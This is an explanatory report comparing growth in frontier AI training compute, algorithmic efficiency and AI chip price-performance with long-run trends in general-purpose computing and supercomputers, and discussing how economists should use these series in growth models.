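# Trends in frontier AI training compute and algorithmic efficiency compared with general-purpose computing, and what they mean for models of economic growth

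## What is being measured, and why do growth models need it?

An AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it by having computers adjust these values repeatedly using text, images or other data. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. For the largest language models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The performance of AI chips per dollar has grown much more slowly, by about 49% a year since 2023. If both rates held for ten years, training compute would grow by a factor of nearly ten million, while chip performance per dollar would grow by a factor of 54.

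Both numbers describe computers getting more powerful, and an economist modeling AI's effect on growth could reasonably use either. A growth model is a small set of equations for how an economy's output rises as people, machines and know-how accumulate. If machines can take over more of the work that people do, output may grow faster, and when that happens depends heavily on how fast the machines improve.

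### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Chips often multiply and add in one step, which *Estimation*, the methods page for Epoch AI's database of models, counts as two FLOP. FLOP/s, the number of FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip commonly used for comparison, near 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion) with 16-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed but makes its arithmetic less precise. Epoch AI's totals for training compute don't adjust for this, so some of the growth in FLOP reflects less precise operations.

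Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023) and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Developers often do not disclose the details, and the GPT-4 estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and running time. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction for estimates of this kind. A trend across many models is more reliable than any single estimate, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

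When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, anyone can work out its training compute. Passing one token (a word or piece of a word) forward through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more. The standard rule for language models is therefore training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed. The original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, needed about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP for a forward pass on one token. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, and by the 7.5 billion tokens it processed, gives a total of 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

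Inference, running a finished model to do work, needs only the forward pass. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so processing each token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and training it took as much compute as processing about 900 billion tokens. Inference has become more important to what models can do, but training compute does not include it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now let models use extra compute on intermediate steps before they answer, with large gains in mathematics, software and science.

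Price-performance is the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides each chip's FLOP/s by its launch price. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 provides seventeen times as much computing speed per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Since it also costs six times as much, it is about a hundred times as fast. The 49% figure comes from a different calculation, in which Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. That ratio jumps when buyers move to a new generation of chips and stays nearly flat in between.

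The compute stock is the combined speed of all AI chips installed at a given time. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, which adds roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to the world's stock. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, so it depends on both speed and time. At 40% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform as many operations as Grok 4's training required in about ten days. The stock also supports everyone's research and inference. A company's largest training run can temporarily grow faster than the stock if the company gives that run a larger share of it.

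Algorithmic efficiency measures improvements in method. If a developer needed 10²⁴ FLOP last year to reach a certain exam score, and needs only 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP this year because the algorithms and data are better, algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of four. Epoch AI gives a real example by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took similar amounts of training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

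Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. In most published estimates, efficiency grows several-fold a year, though the error bars are very wide. Effective compute therefore probably grows much faster than training compute alone, which grows fivefold a year.

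The product assumes that a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale, which is a simplification. It also accounts poorly for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model needs little compute because the large one has already been trained. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it does not give a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP the abilities of a model that would otherwise have needed ten times as much, unless that larger model already exists.

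### From yearly factors to doubling times

Writers on AI quote the same trend in several forms, and it helps to be able to move between them. If a quantity multiplies by g every year, it has multiplied by gᵗ after t years. It has doubled when gᵗ = 2, which happens at t = ln 2 / ln g years, or

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, which is 5.2 months for g = 5. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the same growth is log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year, or 0.70 for g = 5. A doubling time of d months corresponds to a yearly growth factor of g = 2^(12/d).

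| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An income growing 2% a year | 1.02 | 35 years | 0.009 | 1.2 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 21 months | 0.17 | 54 |
| AI computing capacity sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 9,500 |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5 | 6.6 months | 0.54 | 280,000 |
| Frontier training compute | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 9.8 million |

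The last four yearly factors are from Epoch AI. The last column is simple compounding, not a forecast. Orders of magnitude make it easier than yearly factors do to divide growth among its sources, because when a quantity is the product of several others, their orders of magnitude add up.

### Chips, time and money

Training compute breaks down in two ways, and both are true by definition. The first is physical:

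training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × running time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. They spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%. Epoch AI uses the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Multiplying those chip-days by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip and 30% utilisation gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

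Only one of the four terms, speed per chip, reflects better chips. Epoch AI split the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 along these lines and found that the number of chips and the running time had each grown faster than speed per chip. Running time will not keep growing for long, since Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months.

The second breakdown is financial:

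training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Grok 4 cost $500 million, spreading the price of the hardware over its working life and charging each model for the months it used. Compute rose 24-fold between the two models and spending rose 12.5-fold, so FLOP per dollar rose only 1.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 80% of the increase in compute. These are two rounded estimates, but the broader trend gives nearly the same answer. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, FLOP per dollar must grow 1.43-fold a year (5 / 3.5), which is close to the measured improvement in chips, and spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute.

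Dividing growth in compute by growth in cost gives the growth in FLOP per dollar only when both series cover the same models and years. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier estimate that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in compute since 2020 by that figure would imply that FLOP per dollar doubles every year, much faster than chips have improved.

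The fivefold annual growth in training compute comes largely from growth in spending, which faces limits that engineering does not. If the cost of the largest training run kept growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it would reach about $138 trillion after ten years, more than the world economy now produces in a year.

### A production function

Economists describe an economy's output with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The inputs in the simplest version are labour (L), the hours people work, and capital (K), the machines, buildings and software they work with. A bakery's production function, for example, gives the number of loaves it can make a day with any combination of bakers and ovens.

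The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. If the bakery has $100,000 left after paying for flour and power, and $60,000 of that goes to wages, its capital share is 40%. The share also indicates how much an extra bit of capital adds to output, at least in competitive markets, where each input is paid what it contributes. With a capital share of 40%, a 3% rise in capital adds about 1.2% to output, and a 1% rise in hours adds about 0.6%. If output rose by 2.5%, about 0.7 percentage points are left over. Economists call this remainder growth in total factor productivity. It covers better methods, better organisation and anything else not counted as machines or hours.

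Capital-augmenting progress lets each machine do more work. An oven that bakes twice as fast does the work of two old ovens, so a model can count it as two. Economists usually represent this progress by multiplying the capital stock, K, by a factor B that grows over time. The economy then behaves as if it had BK machines rather than K.

How much that helps depends on how well machines can stand in for people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms use more machines per worker, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. A taxi that needs exactly one driver has σ = 0, since a second taxi is useless without a second driver. When σ is above 1, firms respond to cheaper machines by buying so many more that their total spending on machines rises relative to wages, and the capital share goes up. When σ is below 1 the share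 goes down, and the scarce human input holds output back however good the machines become. A common formula with all these parts in it is

Y = A × [a(BK)^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ,

where Y is output, A is total factor productivity and a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The formula implies that the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (BK/L)^r.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built a growth model of this family to test whether computing could cause growth to accelerate sharply. He writes in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the key question is how far information can substitute for conventional inputs. A blog post on the paper, *Failed Singularity Model*, quotes a simulation with σ = 1.25 and capital-augmenting progress of 10% a year. With that elasticity, r is 0.2, so each doubling of machine input per worker raises the ratio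 of capital income to labour income by only 15%. That ratio has to double for the capital share to rise from one third to one half, which takes five doublings of machine input per worker, a 32-fold increase. Growth speeds up as the capital share rises, even if machine input grows no faster than before. If machine input grows 10% a year and the workforce stays the same size, output grows about 3.3% a year when the capital share is a third and 5% when it is a half.

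### What counts as machine input?

Such a model needs a series for BK, the machine input, but no statistical office publishes a figure for how much human work AI systems could do. Modellers therefore borrow one of three trends from computing. Hardware price-performance measures how much computing a dollar buys, and its gains reach anyone who buys a chip. Frontier training compute follows the most capable models more closely, but only a few companies train them. Algorithmic efficiency raises what a given chip can achieve, and others can easily copy a method once it is known. With σ = 1.25 and a fixed number of machines and workers, the five doublings take 36 years at Nordhaus's 10% a year, nearly nine years at the 49% rate for AI chips and just over two years at the fivefold rate of frontier training. The last figure is wrong because most of the fivefold growth, as the two breakdowns of training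 compute show, comes from buying more chips and running them for longer, and extra chips belong in K in a production function. A modeller who puts the whole factor of five into B treats those purchases as technical progress, and counts them twice if K also grows in the model.

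## How fast does general-purpose computing improve?

Hardware price-performance has a longer record than frontier training compute or algorithmic efficiency, because people paid for arithmetic long before electronic computers existed. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, from early calculators to the desktop computers of 2006, with a clerk working by hand. The inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, nearly all of it after 1944.

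### The cost of a standard computation

Nordhaus measured each machine's computer power against a person doing sums on paper. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a computer power of one, and he estimated how many times as fast each machine was. To estimate cost, he charged each machine 10% a year in interest and 10% in depreciation, assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs. Work that took a person 278 hours cost about $458 by hand, in 2006 dollars. The same work cost about a seventh of a billionth of a dollar on the median machine of 2000–2006.

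Computer speeds are hard to compare over time because many early machines could only add. Nordhaus used addition time for those machines, formulas that also include memory and word length for later ones, and benchmarks for recent decades. The benchmarks time a computer on a set of programs such as chess, file compression and fluid dynamics. He chained these measures into one index. Errors can accumulate in such a chain, so he arranged a direct test in which a Dell PC did 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The PC was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person in the test and 4.1 × 10¹¹ times as fast according to the index, which is close for an index with so many links.

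The index covers little beyond the processor and memory. A blog post, *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025), criticizes it for ignoring storage and the movement of data in and out of the machine. Nordhaus concedes that he also leaves out software and networks, but he thinks the index probably understates progress, because no early computer could do most of today's tasks at any price.

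Progress was also uneven. Computing per dollar grew 1.57-fold a year in the decade after 1945, 1.24-fold from 1975 to 1985 and 2.1-fold from 1985 to 1995.

### What 53% a year means

In his paper on the Singularity, Nordhaus extended the series to 2014 and wrote that the cost of a computation had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940. Modellers can convert this rate into a yearly factor in several ways, with very different results.

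Taken literally, a 53% yearly fall in cost leaves 47% of the previous year's cost, so computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1/0.47 = 2.13 a year. But the 2007 paper gives its growth rates as logarithmic rates, where a rate of x means a yearly factor of eˣ, which makes the factor e^0.53 = 1.70. The 53% could also be ordinary compound growth in computing per dollar, which gives a factor of 1.53.

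Of the three annual factors, only 1.53 fits the total fall in the cost of computing. Over 74 years, a factor of 2.13 compounds to about 10²⁴, 1.70 to about 10¹⁷ and 1.53 to about 5 × 10¹³. The total fall cannot be much more than 10¹⁴, because the median machine of 1900–1939 cost $92 per million standard computations and Nordhaus's chart of the extended series stops at 10⁻¹² dollars. An earlier version of the work also supports this. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) reported that computer power grew 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. If that were a logarithmic rate, it would mean a gain about 180 times as large as the whole improvement from pencil and paper to 2006 that he later reported.

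Over the long run, computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.53 a year. At that rate it doubles every 20 months and grows 70-fold in ten years, and the cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 35% a year. A modeller who mistook the 53% for a logarithmic growth rate would calculate 200-fold growth over the same ten years.

### Moore's law and the slowdown in processors

Moore's law describes growth in the number of components on a chip, not changes in the chip's speed or price. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that this number had been doubling every year. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) gives the usual modern version, a doubling every 18 to 24 months, which is a yearly factor of 1.59 to 1.41.

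Computing performance and transistor counts can grow at quite different rates. Computing per dollar grew about 1.45-fold a year between 1945 and 1980, and much of that growth came before chips existed. From 1982 to 2001, by Nordhaus's measure, computer power outpaced Moore's law by 18% a year. Smaller transistors switched faster and used less power, so a chip's power consumption depended on its area rather than on how many transistors it held. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004, when heat began to limit how fast chips could run. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them for more cores (separate processors on one chip), which help only when a program can split its work into parallel pieces.

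Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the main processors in ordinary computers. They matched benchmark scores to chip prices and found that improvement slowed sharply. They report growth in base-10 logarithms, so their "19.5%" for 2000–2005 means improvement by a factor of 10^0.195, or 1.57, a year. The factor fell to 1.23 for 2005–2015 and 1.03 for 2015–2022.

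The last number probably understates the improvement. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them, the time to finish a single task in floating-point arithmetic, computing became about 15% more expensive each year after 2015. Without that benchmark, the factor would be 1.09. On the two benchmarks that measure how many tasks a chip completes in a given time, and so reflect the benefit of extra cores, the factor was 1.10 and 1.13. The scores also come mostly from high-end servers, so they may not represent laptops and phones well.

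Improvement in graphics processing units (GPUs), which AI developers adopted because they do many calculations in parallel, slowed less. Their performance per dollar at a fixed 32-bit precision grew 1.39-fold a year from 2006 to 2015 and 1.21-fold a year from 2015 to 2022. How fast computing as a whole improved therefore depends on how much of it runs on GPUs. The combined factor for 2015–2022 would be 1.04 if the GPU share had reached only 5% by 2022, and 1.21 if it had reached 50%.

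### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed in solving a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Nordhaus wrote that supercomputer speed grew 82% a year over 2007–2016 and that the fastest machine of 2016 reached 93 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The 82% is a compound rate, because the record holder of November 2006 ran at 0.28 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and reaching 93 × 10¹⁵ from there takes compound growth of about 83% a year.

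He then projected that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a common estimate for the human brain, by 2017. By his own numbers, the date should have been 2020, because speed had to rise another 10.8-fold, which takes four years at 82% a year.

That step took until June 2022, when Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first US system above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2025). Taking six years is equivalent to growth of 49% a year. ServeTheHome's *Top500 June 2022 Our New Systems Analysis Top Shuffle but Little Change* (2022) found the June 2022 list relatively meager outside the top ten. Other machines may have reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s earlier without appearing on the list, because China's national laboratories, among others, do not submit their clusters, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings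 This Time Around* (2025).

Growth was already showing signs of slowing when Nordhaus made his projection. The Next Platform (2015) had reported that the list's growth was at an all-time low. *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, also from The Next Platform, dates the start of the decline to 2008 and links it to the end of Dennard scaling.

Growth has stayed slower since. The current leader is LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes it as using only CPUs and no AI accelerators. Its speed of 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s implies that the top speed has grown about 35% a year since 2016. The combined speed of all 500 machines depends less on any single installation. It rose from 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in November 2020 (TOP500, 2020) to 19.57 × 10¹⁸ in November 2026 (翁, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 2026). That is growth of 42% a year, but the total grew only 4.4%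 in the last six months of that period.

The November 2026 list has 27 new systems, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes this to AI data centres taking the new hardware. If so, the recent slowdown reflects who is buying the hardware more than how fast it improves. The list has never measured price-performance, since a government can top it by spending more. In the early 2000s, an IBM supercomputer cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell PC.

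### Official price indices

Government price indexes more closely reflect what buyers pay. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis adjusts computer prices for quality, and its index for computers and peripherals fell 17.8% a year relative to general prices between 1990 and 2004. Nordhaus compared this with his own finding that the cost of computer power fell 57.5% a year between 1990 and 2002. Both are logarithmic rates, equivalent to prices falling by factors of 1.19 and 1.78 a year, or 6 and 314 over ten years.

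Part of the gap arises because official indices infer quality from features such as memory size. Nordhaus found that they contained no direct test of performance. Another part comes from the components other than the processor. A Dell desktop that sold for $809 in late 2005 contained a $218 processor, and the drives, ports and software that made up most of the rest did not get cheaper as fast. Nordhaus's example suggests that this matters less than the method, since removing the extras changes a 45% yearly decline to 48%. The price of the whole machine is more relevant to a firm equipping an office. The cost of computation is more relevant to a model in which computing replaces human thought, although using the processor still requires buying the rest of the machine.

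More recent official data also show a slowdown, though from a much lower starting rate. Coyle and Hampton compare their results with a US producer price index for semiconductor devices, which implies yearly factors of 1.06 for 2000–2005, 1.05 for 2005–2015 and 1.03 for 2015–2022. The index covers "other" devices and parts such as wafers and heat sinks, so it matches processors imperfectly.

### AI chips and number precision

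AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, close to Nordhaus's long-run 53% and far above the recent rates for CPUs. But Epoch AI found almost no improvement up to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. A rate measured over so short a period depends heavily on the start and end dates, so modellers should be wary of extrapolating it for decades.

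Lower precision can also inflate the figures for AI hardware. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) includes a second benchmark that lets machines do much of the calculation with shorter numbers, then recover 64-bit accuracy mathematically. El Capitan, a US supercomputer with AMD accelerators, runs 9.6 times as fast on this benchmark as on the standard test. A SoftBank machine with Nvidia's B200 chips runs 24.4 times as fast, and LineShine only 3.6 times. If a data series switched from the standard test to this one over ten years, the SoftBank machine's speedup alone would add 38% a year to measured growth. Even halving the number of bits once roughly doubles a chip's speed, which adds 26% a year when spread over three years.

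If an AI model works as well with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, its owner gets more useful work for each dollar by using 8-bit numbers. But a climate modeller who needs 64-bit arithmetic gets none of that gain, so it does not belong in a measure of general-purpose computing.

### When computing gets more expensive

AI demand can also push prices up for everyone else. Coyle and Hampton suggest this is one reason single-task floating-point computing became more expensive after 2015. They also point to supply shocks since 2020, including the pandemic, though the slowdown in processors began earlier. A growth model that assumes a constant rate of hardware improvement cannot capture such a reversal.

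The table gives all the series as yearly factors so they can be compared. For prices, the factor is the growth in what a dollar buys.

| Series | Period | Yearly factor | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, long run | 1940–2014 | 1.53 | Nordhaus | Machine and running costs; leaves out software and networks |
| Moore's law | Usual modern version | 1.41–1.59 | Coyle and Hampton | Transistors per chip; no speed or price |
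| CPU performance per dollar | 2000–2005 | 1.57 | Coyle and Hampton | Processor only, average of four benchmarks |
| CPU performance per dollar | 2005–2015 | 1.23 | Coyle and Hampton | Same |
| CPU performance per dollar | 2015–2022 | 1.03 | Coyle and Hampton | Same; 1.09 without one outlying benchmark |
| GPU performance per dollar | 2015–2022 | 1.21 | Coyle and Hampton | Processor only, fixed 32-bit precision |
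| Official US computer price index | 1990–2004 | 1.19 | Nordhaus | Whole computers and peripherals, adjusted for features |
| Official US semiconductor price index | 2015–2022 | 1.03 | Coyle and Hampton | "Other" semiconductor devices and parts |
| Fastest supercomputer | 2007–2016 | 1.82 | Nordhaus | Speed at 64 bits; rises with spending |
| Fastest supercomputer | 2016–2026 | 1.35 | Nordhaus; TOP500 | Same |
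| All TOP500 machines combined | 2020–2026 | 1.42 | TOP500; 翁 | Same; leaves out machines whose owners submit no results |
| AI chip performance per dollar | Since 2023 | 1.49 | Epoch AI | AI chips sold each quarter, weighted by spending |

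## How fast does the compute behind frontier AI models grow?

Developers of the largest AI models have increased training compute by four to five times a year since 2010. Most of the evidence comes from one database, which contained more than 3,700 models by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

The oldest entries in Epoch AI's database date from 1950. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, drew more than 1,000 citations or had over a million monthly users. Frontier models are those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released, though some studies of language models use the top five. Many entries have no compute figure, and the main regression on notable models since 2010 includes only 428 models.

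### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Some developers publish a model's training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI estimates it, either by counting operations based on the model's parameters and training data or by multiplying the computing power of the chips by their running time. It prefers the first method because the second usually requires guessing how much of the chips' capacity was used.

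Estimates of training compute can depend heavily on details that developers do not report. MedBERT, a medical model from 2021, trained for a week (604,800 seconds) on a single Nvidia V100. At the chip's peak 16-bit speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, that comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But the developers did not report the numerical precision or whether they used the chip's fast matrix circuits, and Epoch AI notes that this could change the estimate by a factor of four. At a quarter of the speed, the total would be 5.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The database gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is between the two.

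Developers often publish neither the size nor the hardware of the most important commercial models. Epoch AI then infers training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to training compute for models where it knows both, and uses the curve to estimate the compute behind the undisclosed model's score. This works only if the model's algorithms are about as efficient as those of the models used to fit the curve. Because these estimates already assume a relationship between compute and scores, they can't be used to study how compute affects ability, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from such studies.

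Estimates of training compute can change a lot when the developer hasn't disclosed the figure. Epoch AI's list of notable models up to September 2025 puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A later copy of the data, on a web page titled *Power & grid demand*, puts it at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.2-fold a year. If the Grok 4 estimate were off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the true annual rate would be between 3.4-fold and 5.2-fold. An error of up to a factor of ten would widen that range to between 2.7-fold and 6.6-fold. A regression on many models depends less on any single estimate, but it would still be skewed if the estimates for all the recent models were wrong in the same direction.

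### Growth rates by sample

Epoch AI's headline figure is that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, although the regression published with it gives 4.7-fold. The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Most of the other rates in the table come from a study that Epoch AI published in May 2024.

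| Sample | Period | Yearly factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010–2025 | 4.7 | 4.3–5.2 |
| Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
| Top 10 models of any kind | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top 10 models of any kind | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |
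| Top 5 language models | Since 2020 | 5 | 4–6 |

The 9.5 figure for language models reflects a period of catching up. They used little compute in 2017, and developers scaled them quickly until about 2020, when GPT-3 matched the training compute of the largest models of any kind. After that, their training compute grew at about the same rate as that of other frontier models.

Growth in the compute used to train frontier models slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used only a small part of the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

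Estimated growth after 2018 falls from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems of 2017, are included. Both used most of their compute to simulate games, and Epoch AI excluded them as outliers. But the later list's estimates for both are below 10²¹ FLOP, less than Google's translation system of 2016, so by the figures in that list of notable models they would not be outliers.

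Other choices affect the estimated growth rate less. The May 2024 study found similar rates for every definition of the frontier from the single largest model to the top 20. It also checked whether steady growth from GPT-3 would have predicted the compute used for later models. By March 2023, growth of four times a year would have given 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and five times a year 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4, released that month, is estimated to have used 2 × 10²⁵.

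Even the narrow interval of 4 to 6 times per year leaves a lot of uncertainty in an economic model that runs over decades. After ten years, sixfold annual growth gives 58 times as much compute as fourfold annual growth.

### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the three main sources of growth in training compute among top-10 models since 2018. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, running time 1.53-fold and speed per chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the growth came from more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from faster chips.

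The three factors multiply to 3.65, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The figures differ because many entries lack at least one of the three factors. Among models that have all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models have data on it.

The shares are fairly stable across samples. Using the top 5, 10 or 15 models makes no statistically significant difference, although the increase in the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth in the top 5. Starting in 2017, 2018 or 2019 gives similar results, except that speed per chip grows 1.6-fold a year when the sample starts in 2017.

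On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78% of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, and the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance accounts for 25% (ln 1.49 / ln 5). The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because Epoch AI estimated the trends separately and over different periods: training compute since 2020, chip prices only since 2023. The hardware share falls to 19% with the slower price-performance gain of 1.35-fold a year that Epoch AI used in its work on run length. The split between spending and hardware is similar to the physical breakdown, in which more chips and longer runs, both of which developers have to pay for, together account for 73% of the growth.

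Spending growth is less certain than these percentages suggest. The 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues found covers models only up to 2023. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, cost rose threefold a year, which lies between that rate and Epoch AI's current 3.5. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research multiplied yearly spending growth of 2.6 by price-performance growth of 1.35 and got only 3.5-fold growth in compute, before counting longer training runs. Over ten years, fivefold yearly growth gives 35 times as much compute as 3.5-fold growth.

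These costs include only the part of the hardware's value that a training run uses up. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses 28% of its value in a year, so a three-month run on new chips costs about 8% of their purchase price, plus energy. They estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run. The cost of a run also excludes staff pay, which, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models for which they estimated it.

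### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's data lists GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between a sixth and a third of GPT-4.5's total, depending on which GPT-4.5 estimate is right. Every earlier numbered generation of GPT used more compute than the one before, typically about 100 times as much.

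Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers train models. Developers first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it to shape its behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. New methods for training models to reason step by step then made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, by adding post-training, developers could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance.

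OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time, and its competitors were catching up. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research probably still rose, from around $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The saving may not last. One estimate has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it will match pre-training in eight months. After that, scaling post-training further takes as much compute as scaling pre-training did. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, similarly argued in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that pre-training would scale up again once reasoning methods reached the same diminishing returns.

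But even if the largest runs return to their old trend, they may not produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. An economist who used the largest run as a measure of AI capability in that period would have overstated the growth in compute behind the leading models and missed the improvement in training methods.

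The shift to post-training also makes compute harder to measure. Reinforcement learning leaves chips idle more of the time than pre-training does, so the same number of chip-hours yields fewer operations. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated training costs at two Chinese companies, assuming 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. And if a large model writes the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

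### The largest known run in late 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known, though the model was more than a year old. If nobody had trained a larger one by December 2026, the record would have grown only 3.1-fold a year since GPT-3.

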